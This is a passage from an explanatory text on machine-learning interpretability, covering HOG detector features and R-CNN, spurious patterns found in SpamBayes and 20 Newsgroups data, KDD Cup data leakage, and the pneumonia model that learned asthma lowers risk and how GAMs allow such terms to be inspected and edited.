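*Visualizing Object Detection Features*, a longer version of the paper, describes a method that produces several pictures from one vector, since a single picture doesn't show the others that would also fit. The method penalizes each new picture for resembling the earlier ones. For a HOG vector of a man, the pictures differed only slightly, in the position of his head and of an edge in the background. That makes the general shape more trustworthy than the fine detail. But all the pictures come from the same dictionary, so they share any bias in it.

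### Testing the prediction about data and learning

The prediction about more data held up fairly well for detectors of the same type. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues trained sets of HOG templates on growing numbers of photographs in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015). Performance stopped improving at about 10 templates per category and about 100 examples per template. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports a similar result for the deformable part model. Increasing the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images gave a modest gain that levelled off.

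The same two studies are evidence against the claim that only the features were holding detectors back. Zhu and colleagues, including Carl Vondrick, also tested models that shared parts between templates and could combine them into templates that never appeared in training. These models did significantly better with the same HOG features, and the researchers say the limit they had found was "not a limitation of the feature space". In the *Context Forest* experiments, a detector that trains a separate classifier for each example kept improving as the data grew, although it never caught up with the deformable part model.

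Neither study tracked individual false alarms, so every version of the detector may have mistaken the patch of sea for a car. Both studies measured overall accuracy and showed that the learning method and the features could each be improved.

### Changing the features

The strongest evidence that HOG caused the false alarms came from a detector that replaced HOG with learned features. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced this detector, R-CNN. It proposes about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, stretches or squeezes each one to 227 by 227 pixels, and passes it through a neural network that produces 4,096 features. A linear model for each category then scores those features. This last step is as simple as it was with handcrafted features, but nobody had defined what the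 learned features measured.

These are the AP values on PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Category | Deformable part model | R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Person | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Chair | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cat | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Horse | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The improvement for cars supports Vondrick and colleagues, since people viewing HOG reconstructions had been unable to beat the detector there. The much larger improvement for cats is more ambiguous, because people had already shown that the HOG vectors of cats contained evidence the detector wasn't using. A better learner might have achieved some of that gain without new features.

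However, R-CNN changed more than the features. It also chose its regions differently, and its network was first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images. Girshick and colleagues could rule out the choice of regions as the main reason for the improvement by comparing R-CNN with an earlier system that used the same method to propose regions. That system described the regions with handcrafted SIFT features and classified them with a more complex, non-linear model. Its average AP on PASCAL VOC 2010 was 0.35, while R-CNN, with a simpler final classifier, reached 0.50.

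The extra data is harder to separate from the features, because the network learned them from the ImageNet photographs. Even before further training on PASCAL, features from the network's last layer gave an average AP of 0.45 on VOC 2007, well above the deformable part model. More photographs could have changed the weights on HOG features, but not what those features measured. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an error comes from a handcrafted feature or from the data, whereas a learned feature can itself be poor because of a gap in the training data.

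Learning the features did not guarantee a large improvement either. Two other groups used learned features in the deformable part model, one adding them to HOG and the other replacing HOG with them. They reached average APs of 0.29 and 0.34, compared with 0.34 for the standard version. These scores were 0.025 and 0.04 higher than those of the groups' own baseline models, which were weaker than the standard version.

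Girshick and colleagues used Hoiem and colleagues' error types to compare R-CNN with the deformable part model. A much larger share of R-CNN's top false alarms came from badly placed boxes, and a smaller share came from confusing objects with background or with each other. We would expect this shift if HOG had been causing many of the confusions, but the shares alone don't show whether R-CNN would have rejected the patch of sea. The breakdown also led them to train a linear model that adjusted each box using the network's features, which raised the average AP from 0.54 to 0.59. They could find this fault without knowing what any of the features meant, because sorting the errors required only the detector's boxes and the correct answers.

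## Learned patterns that came from how the data was collected

Even when every feature value is correct, a model can learn a rule that is useless outside its training data. This happens most easily when the two classes of examples come from different sources, as in the email data, where "george" and 650 marked the collectors' own mail. Such a rule relies on a spurious pattern, which predicts the answer in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the task. Named features helped people catch these patterns, because someone who saw "george" near the top of a list could ask why that name predicted the answer.

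### Mail from two archives

The programmers who built SpamBayes in 2002 discussed their mistakes on public mailing lists. Tim Peters tested the filter on 20,000 good messages from python-list, a mailing list about the programming language Python, and 13,750 spam messages that one man, Bruce Guenter, had collected. Peters (2002), in *The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results*, wrote that all his early attempts failed because some difference between the two archives made the task trivial. He listed four:

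- Mailman, the software that ran the mailing list, had added its own headers to every good message, and none of the spam had them.
- Mailman had also put the list's name in every subject line.
- The spam headers were full of Guenter's email addresses.
- Lines in the spam files ended with the two characters that Windows uses, and lines in the good mail with the single character that Unix uses.

The line endings mattered most in versions of the filter whose features were short strings of characters instead of words.

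Peters made all the line endings the same and had the program ignore the headers completely. He knew that headers also contain good evidence, but he didn't want to write code that removed only the accidental clues, because the results would then partly measure his own insight. Using only the words in the body, the filter flagged about 0.7% of the good messages and missed 5 to 6% of the spam.

Peters later tried counting how often each kind of header line appeared. According to Peters (2002), in *test sets?*, this cut the number of good messages wrongly flagged from nine to two. Peters also printed the counts for each feature, and the Mailman version header occurred in 3,559 good messages and 19 spam messages. Anyone who looked only at the error rates would have missed this and kept the new features. Barry Warsaw, who worked on Mailman, confirmed that the software added this header and two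 others like it, so Peters took them out.

A later entry in the *test sets?* discussion reported restoring a few headers that nobody suspected of coming from Mailman or Guenter's email setup. One of them, X-Complaints-To, stopped the filter from flagging six of the 14 good messages it had flagged before. The entry did not settle whether these headers merely separated newsgroup posts from other mail.

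Peters still had to skip the "To" and "Received" headers, which he suspected would be very valuable in real use. Without them, the filter couldn't learn anything from "undisclosed recipients" in a "To" line, for example. A message quoted in *A couple of small tokenizer experiments* (Baxter, 2002) confirms that the filter still ignored that line in November. Peters had also left out subject lines because he wrongly thought Mailman's additions made them unusable, according to SpamBayes' *Pre-Sourceforge ChangeLog*. When he restored them, along with some smaller changes, false alarms fell from 23 to 13 and missed spam rose from 337 to 353, though he considered neither change statistically significant.

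The restriction also had a benefit. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains that the developers worked harder than most to find evidence in the body of a message. One of their first ideas, special tokens for web addresses, halved the share of spam that got through.

### Old spam and new mail

Jeremy Hylton, another programmer, tried the filter on his own mail, with about 1,100 good messages and 1,100 spam. It missed 20 to 30% of the spam, so he added a feature for every word in every header. Hylton (2002) reported in *understanding high false negative rate* that this "worked too well". The classifier had learned from the "Received" and "Date" headers that most of his spam was old and most of his good mail was new. A large part of his spam dated from 2000.

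Hylton removed three headers that contained timestamps, as well as those that his mail reader had added. The filter then missed 7 to 21% of the spam, compared with 11 to 28% in an earlier run that used headers differently. He didn't give the error rates with the dates left in, so the effect of removing them is unknown. Some information about dates may also have remained. One of the strongest remaining signs of good mail was version 2.0.13 of Mailman, and a version number can show roughly when someone sent a message.

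Some people trained SpamBayes on current spam and old good mail, and it quickly learned that any email dated 2001 was good. Such a filter would let through spam with a false 2001 date, and the date would not help classify new messages.

Peters (2002), in *mining dates?*, warned that dates gave "good results for bogus reasons" but encouraged a colleague to try the time of day. The colleague had noticed that spam arrived at a fairly constant rate, while people mostly sent good mail during waking hours. That difference has a plausible cause and doesn't depend on the year someone saved the messages.

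### False alarms that were really spam

Peters read the messages in his archive of good mail that his filter had flagged as spam. The first was a chain letter about turning $6 into $1,000, the second recommended a stock, and the third advertised a Hong Kong maker of plastic products. All three were spam that had reached the mailing list and been archived with the good mail. When he wrote his first report, he had not yet found a false alarm.

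He replaced the obvious spam with other messages from the archive, and Peters reported the next day that the false alarm rate had fallen to about 0.2%, or about eight false alarms in a test set of 4,000 good messages instead of about 28. "FREE" in capitals also became one of the strongest signs of spam, presumably because the misfiled messages had been lowering its spam probability. Hylton also had to remove spam from his good mail that had gone unnoticed.

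This way of cleaning data finds a mislabeled message only when the model's classification differs from the label. If a misfiled spam looked like ordinary list mail, the filter would have accepted it, and Peters would have had no reason to read it. Nobody had checked all of the roughly 160,000 messages in the full archive.

### One fact counted many times

Some of the remaining false alarms were real. In one, a beginner asked whether there was a version of Python with an extension for Prolog, another programming language. The message contained the question twice, once as plain text and once in HTML, the code used for web pages. The filter gave it a spam probability of 99.996%. Peters printed the fifteen tokens behind this result, which come to the following when converted to log-odds:

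| Evidence | Number of the fifteen tokens | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| HTML code | 9 | 35.2 |
| "Prolog" | 2 | −9.2 |
| "Python" | 2 | −9.2 |
| "Thanks," | 2 | −6.7 |
| Total | 15 | 10.1 |

HTML was a sign of spam on this mailing list, because hardly anyone there used it for legitimate messages. But all nine tokens reflect the single fact that the message contained HTML. If the filter had counted this fact once, with the largest value it allowed for any token, the total would have been −20.5.

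The program also counted every occurrence of a word. It flagged a technical message from Robin Dunn that listed ten files, each marked with the user name "rd". Spammers often ended their messages with random letters, which happened to include "rd", so "rd" had a spam probability of .99. Its ten occurrences added 46 to the log-odds and outweighed five words that strongly suggested good mail. Another message, about cooking pasta, mentioned water seven times, and "water" also had a probability of .99. Graham replied that his own filter counted each word once to avoid this problem, and that "water" had a probability of only .39 in his mail.

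SpamBayes soon did the same, which fixed the problem with "rd" but not the one with HTML. The Prolog message contained seven different HTML tokens and only three different words that suggested good mail. Counting each of these ten tokens once would have raised the total to 16.4, although the program would then have added five more tokens. The formula's assumption of independence fails badly here because a message with the code for the start of a page nearly always has the code for its end.

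Peters tested a remedy, removing HTML tags and retraining. Missed spam rose from 106 messages to 122 and false alarms fell from 13 to 11, so he kept the tags for the time being. In a smaller test, 18 of the 30 most useful tokens were HTML. After he removed the tags, the fourth most useful token was the HTML code for a space.

By December, other parts of the filter had improved enough that the HTML tags no longer helped and only caused false alarms. Peters explained that these included all of the few legitimate HTML messages on the list and a larger number of plain-text messages that discussed HTML. The developers removed most of the tags and later restored a few specific ones, such as the tag that starts a script.

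### "Posting" as a sign of atheism

The 20 Newsgroups collection, often used to test text classifiers, contains about 20,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages in an atheism group from those in a Christianity group. It was correct on 94.0% of held-out messages, but the words it relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

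The features were ordinary words, but the classifier was not linear, so it had no weights that anyone could read. Ribeiro and colleagues used their own method, LIME, which makes thousands of copies of a message with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more. The linear model's weights show roughly which words affected the decision about that message.

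Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore removed many suspect words by hand and trained a second classifier. They tested both classifiers on web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each:

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all words | 94.0% | 57.3% |
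| Trained after removing suspect words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would classify half of the web pages correctly, so the first classifier had learned very little that applied outside the newsgroups. The second classifier still did much worse on web pages than on messages. It may have relied on other spurious words, but web pages also differ from newsgroup messages in style and content.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people without training in machine learning could clean the data. They showed ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ten messages each, with the ten words that had most affected the classifier's decision on each message. Each worker marked words that should not count, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them, producing one new classifier per worker. Five more people inspected each of these ten classifiers, and the researchers repeated the process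 once more, which gave 250 classifiers.

Accuracy on the web pages started at 57.3%. The researchers plot the later results without giving exact figures, but report that the final classifiers generalized much better. Each sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of people's time and removed about 200 words on average. The workers largely agreed, with at least half of them choosing 174 of those words. They had never seen the web pages, so they can't have chosen words to suit that test.

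People can also accept a spurious word because it seems relevant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes a similar classifier for groups about electronics and cryptography. For one message, LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper calls these words relevant and says they make the model seem very credible. But David Sternlight was a frequent contributor to the cryptography group, and Netcom was an internet provider, so two of the three words probably identified a person. Ribeiro and colleagues had found the same fault in the religion data.

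### A patient number that predicted cancer

Data mining contests have repeatedly had a related problem called leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) define it in *Leakage in Data Mining* as the introduction of information about the answer that should not be available. In the best-known examples, the organizers had combined or edited the data before giving it to the contestants.

KDD Cup 2008, a contest organized by Siemens, asked for programs that could find breast cancer in X-ray images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens's software had marked suspicious places in the images and described each with 117 numbers, whose meaning the contestants never learned. The data also included a patient number, which most people would ignore. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, plotted it against the diagnosis and found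 this pattern:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

In the last group, all 18 cancer patients but only three healthy patients had patient numbers below 4,870,000, so every patient in the training data with a number above that limit was healthy. The researchers suspected that the groups came from different hospitals. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

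Perlich and colleagues used the pattern and won. One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. With the patient number, their models listed around 1,100 patients before the first mistake, which typically came within about 200 patients without it. The gain was smaller on the other task, finding the cancers. By the contest's measure, the patient number raised the average share of cancer patients found from about 83% to 88%.

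Deleting the number would not have removed the leak. The researchers took only the suspicious spots that were not cancer and trained a model to predict which group of patients each one came from. Using the 117 image features, it identified the first group with an AUC of 0.865 and the last with an AUC of 0.75, where chance would give 0.5. The images apparently contained traces of their origin, perhaps because the machines had different settings. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every contestant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it. Siemens had not explained the features, so nobody could have found the leak by reading them.

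Another contest that year asked for a model to detect pneumonia caught in hospital. The organizers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, which left some sick patients with no diagnosis. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, explain that certain combinations of blank fields meant that a patient certainly had pneumonia. A team that gave its model the number of diagnoses could have exploited this pattern by accident.

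### Why held-out accuracy didn't catch these faults

Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so any spurious pattern occurs in both. "Posting" predicted atheism about as well in the held-out messages as in the training messages, and Mailman's headers marked good mail in both. In KDD Cup 2008, even the organizers' separate test data had the same link between patient numbers and cancer. A held-out test can show that a pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence in one collection, but not that it will hold in another.

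Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this by adding ten meaningless features to product reviews. In the training and held-out data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In a separate test set, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class. The researchers then searched for pairs of models whose held-out accuracy was within 0.1% of each other but whose accuracy on the separate test set differed by at least 5%. They found enough pairs for their experiment, and held-out accuracy could not have shown which model in each pair was better.

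Sometimes a gain in accuracy is suspicious. In the pneumonia contest, one model treated the number of diagnoses as an ordinary quantity and had an AUC of 0.80. When the team treated each number as a separate category, the AUC rose to 0.88. Rosset and colleagues say such a large gain from such a small change should have raised concerns, as should the odd relationship it implied between the number of diagnoses and the risk of pneumonia.

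### Confirming a spurious pattern

The first step in checking a suspicious feature is to establish how it got its value. Warsaw could identify Mailman's headers at once because he knew the software. Rosset and colleagues recommend checking whether each value was already available when the model would have to make its prediction. They give the example of a model that IBM built to find companies likely to buy its products. The model used the text of company websites, and one strong clue was "Websphere", the name of an IBM product. But the text dated from after the purchases, so many companies probably mentioned Websphere because they had already bought it.

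The next test is to remove the feature and measure accuracy on both the original test data and data from elsewhere. A drop on the original data proves little, because removing a valid feature also lowers accuracy. In the religion experiment, the evidence was that accuracy fell on newsgroup messages but rose on web pages. If accuracy changes on neither dataset, other features may be carrying the same information, as the X-ray images did.

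Removing tokens can also create a new clue. In a message in *correlated clues*, a SpamBayes user reported removing tokens that were common to all the mail from a given list. One of these tokens recorded that an email had a subject line, as almost every email does. Removing it from much of the good mail made it a strong sign of spam.

A quicker test, which needs no retraining, is to add the suspect feature to an example of the opposite class and check whether the prediction changes. Suppose a spam email has a log-odds score of 10 and is sent through a mailing list that adds three Mailman headers. If each header has a spam probability of .01, together they subtract 13.8. The score falls to −3.8 and the spam gets through, even though its text is the same. Removing the feature from an example works the same way. With a linear model, practitioners can calculate the effect from the weight, but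 with other models they have to run the test. A changed prediction shows that the model depends on the feature, but doesn't establish that the dependence is wrong.

Real counterexamples are easy to overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. Only 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature, compared with 25 after the researchers highlighted the parts of each image that had affected the prediction.

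The most convincing test is to collect both classes from the same source and train again. A feature that still helps is unlikely to depend on where the examples came from. Ward (2002), in *The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results*, proposed saving the spam and good mail that arrived at the python.org server during the same weeks. He estimated that collecting as much spam as Guenter's whole collection for 2002 would take ten days, with a few more to set up the server and sort the messages. Data from a single source can still contain misleading patterns. For example, a model trained on ordinary hospital records learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

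### Odd features that were valid

A feature can look senseless and still be good evidence, as the colour code "ff0000" was in Graham's mail. Peters found that ">>>" was among the best indicators of legitimate mail on the Python list. Python prints this prompt when it is waiting for a command, so people often paste it into questions. Removing punctuation to tidy up the text would have discarded this clue.

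A feature can be spurious in one collection and valid in another. In Peters's data, Mailman's headers indicated good mail only because all his good mail came from a mailing list and his spam did not. The headers were also among the strongest signs of good mail in Hylton's inbox. Hylton thought that made sense, because he received a lot of mail from lists that were good at blocking spam. A filter for his inbox could reasonably use the headers, at least until spam started to arrive through those lists.

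Rosset and colleagues argue that even the patient number might have been a legitimate feature. If its ranges had corresponded to regions with different rates of cancer, a model for those regions could have used them, although the region itself would have been a better feature. But if patients ended up in a group because they had cancer, the number revealed the diagnosis the model was supposed to predict. The values and the model's weight for the number could be identical in both cases, so only someone who knew how the patients had received their numbers could tell which case applied.

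## The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University found in hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, unlike most of the spurious patterns in the mail archives and contest data, which would have disappeared if someone had collected all the examples from one source. But it was dangerous in a model meant to help doctors decide which patients could safely stay at home, which is what the researchers wanted to build.

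### How the rule came to light

The records covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Of these, 1,542 (10.86%) died. Medical experts chose 46 features, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained several kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that learned rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk". Every rule that fits a patient casts a weighted vote, and a patient whom no rule fits counts as high risk. The most accurate set of rules was right about 90% of the test patients, but it was useless in practice because it called almost all of them low risk, including 422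 who died. The team therefore penalized the program more for calling a patient who died low risk than for calling a survivor high risk. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the program called 1,521 patients low risk, and 15 of them died. That met the doctors' target of about 1%, although overall accuracy fell to 45%.

Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also produced this rule:

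HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

The rule means that a pneumonia patient with a history of asthma is less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 don't print the rule, so the story relies on what team members wrote later. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. They considered asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals would admit such patients at once, perhaps directly to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

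This explanation is plausible, but the team couldn't have confirmed it from these records, because none of the 46 features describes a patient's treatment or how long the patient waited before seeking help.

### A true pattern that leads to a wrong decision

As a made-up example, suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% die when they go straight to intensive care. Among other patients in hospital, 11% die. The records contain the 5% and 11% death rates but not the 20%, because every asthmatic patient in them received hospital care. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that asthmatic patients have less than half the usual risk. If doctors send them home because of that prediction, their risk rises to 20%.

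The team knew it had no data on patients treated at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This is probably false for patients with asthma. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but the researchers pointed out that such a trial would be unethical.

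The mailing-list headers in Tim Peters's archive marked good mail only because of how he had assembled his collection, but the asthma pattern would appear again in new records from any hospital that treated asthmatic patients the same way. A model that used the pattern would do better on test data than one that didn't. Caruana points out that an insurance company forecasting deaths would be right to use it. The pattern becomes harmful only when doctors use predictions about treated patients to decide whom to treat.

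### Why the team rejected its neural networks

According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the 14,199 patients they led by about 0.02. The team still chose logistic regression for use with real patients.

The researchers reasoned that because the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks must have found it too, though Caruana later wrote only that they were "pretty sure." They could have tested this by changing the asthma value in some patients' records and checking whether the network's predicted risk fell. They also knew of ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients.

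The team worried most about patterns that nobody had thought to test. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see its negative weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

The figures of 0.86 and 0.77 make this choice look more costly than it probably was. They match results that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, obtained on a separate set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. These are the AUCs on 686 test patients:

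| Model | 800 training patients | 1,200 training patients | 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression did much worse with the full training set than with half of it. The researchers suggested that the way they chose its variables might be to blame, so one badly chosen set of variables may account for more than half of the gap. The rule learner, whose rules people could read, came within 0.012 of the network, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 1997 study, the error rates of all eight models on the larger dataset were within one percentage point of each other.

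The 2005 paper also shows how good a risky model can look on test data. The best network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and only five of them had a dire outcome. Doctors actually sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes. The researchers estimated that following the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had received hospital care, and the calculation assumes that they would have done equally well without it.

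### One curve per feature

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, or GAM. Statisticians had developed this kind of model in the 1980s. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the probability that the patient dies, g converts it to log-odds, and b is a constant. Each f is a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In a GAM, the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then rise steeply, without anyone first dividing age into bands.

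Suppose a patient's log-odds of death start at −2.1, which corresponds to the average death rate of 10.86%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient contributes zero, the total is −0.75, or a 32% probability of death. A doctor can read both contributions off the graphs.

A sum of separate curves can't represent how one feature changes another's effect. In this data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The researchers therefore added a few terms that each depend on two features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and called the result a GA2M. People can view each term as a heat map, with one feature along each side and colour showing the contribution to risk.

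To train a GA2M, the program first builds the single-feature curves from many small decision trees, which are flowcharts that split a feature's range into pieces. It then keeps those curves fixed and looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The program kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the finished model had 56 terms. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the variation between runs to calculate error bars for each curve.

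| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with the experts' ranges | 0.843 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (adds up many simple models) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.857 |

The differences are small, but people could read the most accurate model in this comparison. Most of its advantage over logistic regression came from the curves, since the pairs added only 0.003.

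### What the curves revealed

The new model had learned that asthma lowers risk, as expected. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later named heart disease as another example. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, may get faster and more aggressive care, which would lower their risk. Nobody had recognised these other patterns in the 1990s. Caruana says the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, which supports the team's fear that the networks contained faults the rules had not exposed.

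These newer findings are less certain than the asthma rule, partly because the features include the patient's number of diseases. The variable list in the 1997 paper indicates that this number counts asthma, chronic lung disease and eight other conditions. Lung disease therefore affects a prediction twice, through its own term and by adding one to the count. If having one disease instead of none adds 0.2 to the predicted log-odds, and the lung disease term subtracts 0.1, then having only lung disease raises the log-odds by 0.1, even though its own graph slopes downward. The negative term could mean that lung disease is less deadly than the other conditions in the count. The asthma rule avoids this problem because it compared asthmatic patients directly with pneumonia patients in general.

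The name "history of chest pain" may also mislead, because it suggests a long history of heart trouble. The 1997 list has no feature with that name, but has "pleuritic chest pain" in the corresponding place. This is a sharp pain on breathing, and can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If the two names refer to the same feature, patients with this pain may have sought care early because it hurt to breathe, or they may have had a different form of the illness.

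The heart-rate curve was high for very slow and very fast hearts and flat between 40 and 120, where the data had no recorded rates. From this shape, the researchers worked out that 0 stood for both normal and unmeasured rates. A footnote in the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, had already explained that the database recorded both as zero. The graph revealed the problem to people who had either forgotten the footnote or not connected it with heart rate.

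This coding matters when a hospital uses the model. If a nurse enters a normal pulse of 72, the program uses a part of the curve where it had no training patients. The hospital would have to convert normal rates to 0 first, or someone would have to decide what the curve should be in that gap. Caruana and colleagues weren't sure what risk the model should predict there.

Predicted risk also falls after the age of 100. The researchers attributed this to the small number of very old patients, since the error bars were wide enough that the risk could be constant. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests that doctors may treat patients more aggressively once they reach 100. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that a random forest and another tree-based model trained on the same patients showed the same drop, but it was harder to detect in those models.

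### How to edit a term

Deleting a term is easy because the researchers centre every curve, shifting it up or down until its average over the training patients is zero. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and the asthma term is −0.45 for them and +0.05 for everyone else. The average is (0.1 × −0.45) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0. Deleting the term raises the log-odds of asthmatic patients by 0.45 and lowers everyone else's by 0.05, so the average log-odds stay the same. An expert can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

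*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors do this without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, flatten it, draw a straight line across it, or make it rise steadily. For the last option, the program finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients have. The tool records each edit with a note of the reason, and the user can undo the edit later.

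Two physicians on the team used the tool to edit two models. In the pneumonia model, they replaced a sudden jump in risk in the mid-80s with a gradual rise between the ages of 81 and 87. The other model, built from data on 26,564 patients, predicted which children in a large hospital would need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, which delayed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk.

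Some edits were less well justified. The physician removed a peak in risk near 96°F because there was no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. That is reasonable, but doctors can't always tell an error from a fact they didn't know, and if they removed every surprise, the model would only reflect what they already believed. The tool records the reasons for edits, so someone else can at least review the decision.

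### Why deleting the column is not enough

It may seem simpler to remove asthma from the data and train the model again. But Caruana warns against this in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), because it hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. Wheezing is also among the 46 features. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, that 70 of those 100 wheeze, and that 180 of the other 900 do. Of the 250 who wheeze, 28% have asthma, compared with 4% of those who don't. If asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.5 in the records and wheezing has no effect, a model trained without the asthma column will give wheezing a weight of about

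−0.5 × (0.28 − 0.04) = −0.12

The predicted risk is now too low for the 180 wheezing patients without asthma as well as for the 70 with it. There is also no longer an asthma graph where someone could notice the problem. With more features related to asthma, the model could recover more of the original effect.

Caruana therefore recommends keeping the suspicious feature during training, so that its term absorbs as much of the effect as possible, and editing that term afterwards. This works better, but because the features are correlated, training may still have assigned part of the effect of early treatment to wheezing or chronic lung disease. The edited model also still includes asthma in the number of diseases.

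Pair terms can also hide an effect. A program can, without changing any prediction, move the effect from a feature's own curve into a pair term that includes the feature. The asthma curve could then look flat while asthmatic patients got the same low scores as before. Caruana calls this cheating and wants editing tools to detect it. A simple check is to change only the asthma value in a patient's record and see whether the total score changes.

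### Who decides the corrected value?

Test data can't show whether the correction is right. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model in which asthma lowers risk will probably predict their deaths better than the corrected one. GAM Changer displays accuracy for chosen groups of patients as the user edits the model, which can reveal accidental errors, but a good correction may also lower accuracy for asthmatic patients.

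The corrected value therefore has to come from outside the records. Setting the term to zero would treat asthma as making no difference, although the project's doctors believed it increased the danger. A positive value fits their view better, but someone still has to decide whether it should be 0.2 or 2. Raising the predicted risk isn't always safer. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home.

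Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature for the missing cause, such as whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and retraining. They expect that asthma by itself would then raise the predicted risk. This could work if only some asthmatic patients had received prompt care. If all of them had, the new feature couldn't separate the effect of asthma from the effect of care. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. Even a readable model can't learn from that hospital's records what happens to those patients without aspirin.

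A trial can provide some of the missing evidence without denying anyone treatment at random. Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 to give the model's predictions to some doctors and not to others, and compare how their patients fared. Their 2005 paper cites a trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced hospital resource use without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial tests the model together with the doctors' judgement, and a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may overrule a low risk score. The trial could also miss harm to asthmatic patients if only a few of them took part.

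## When readable features failed to reveal a fault

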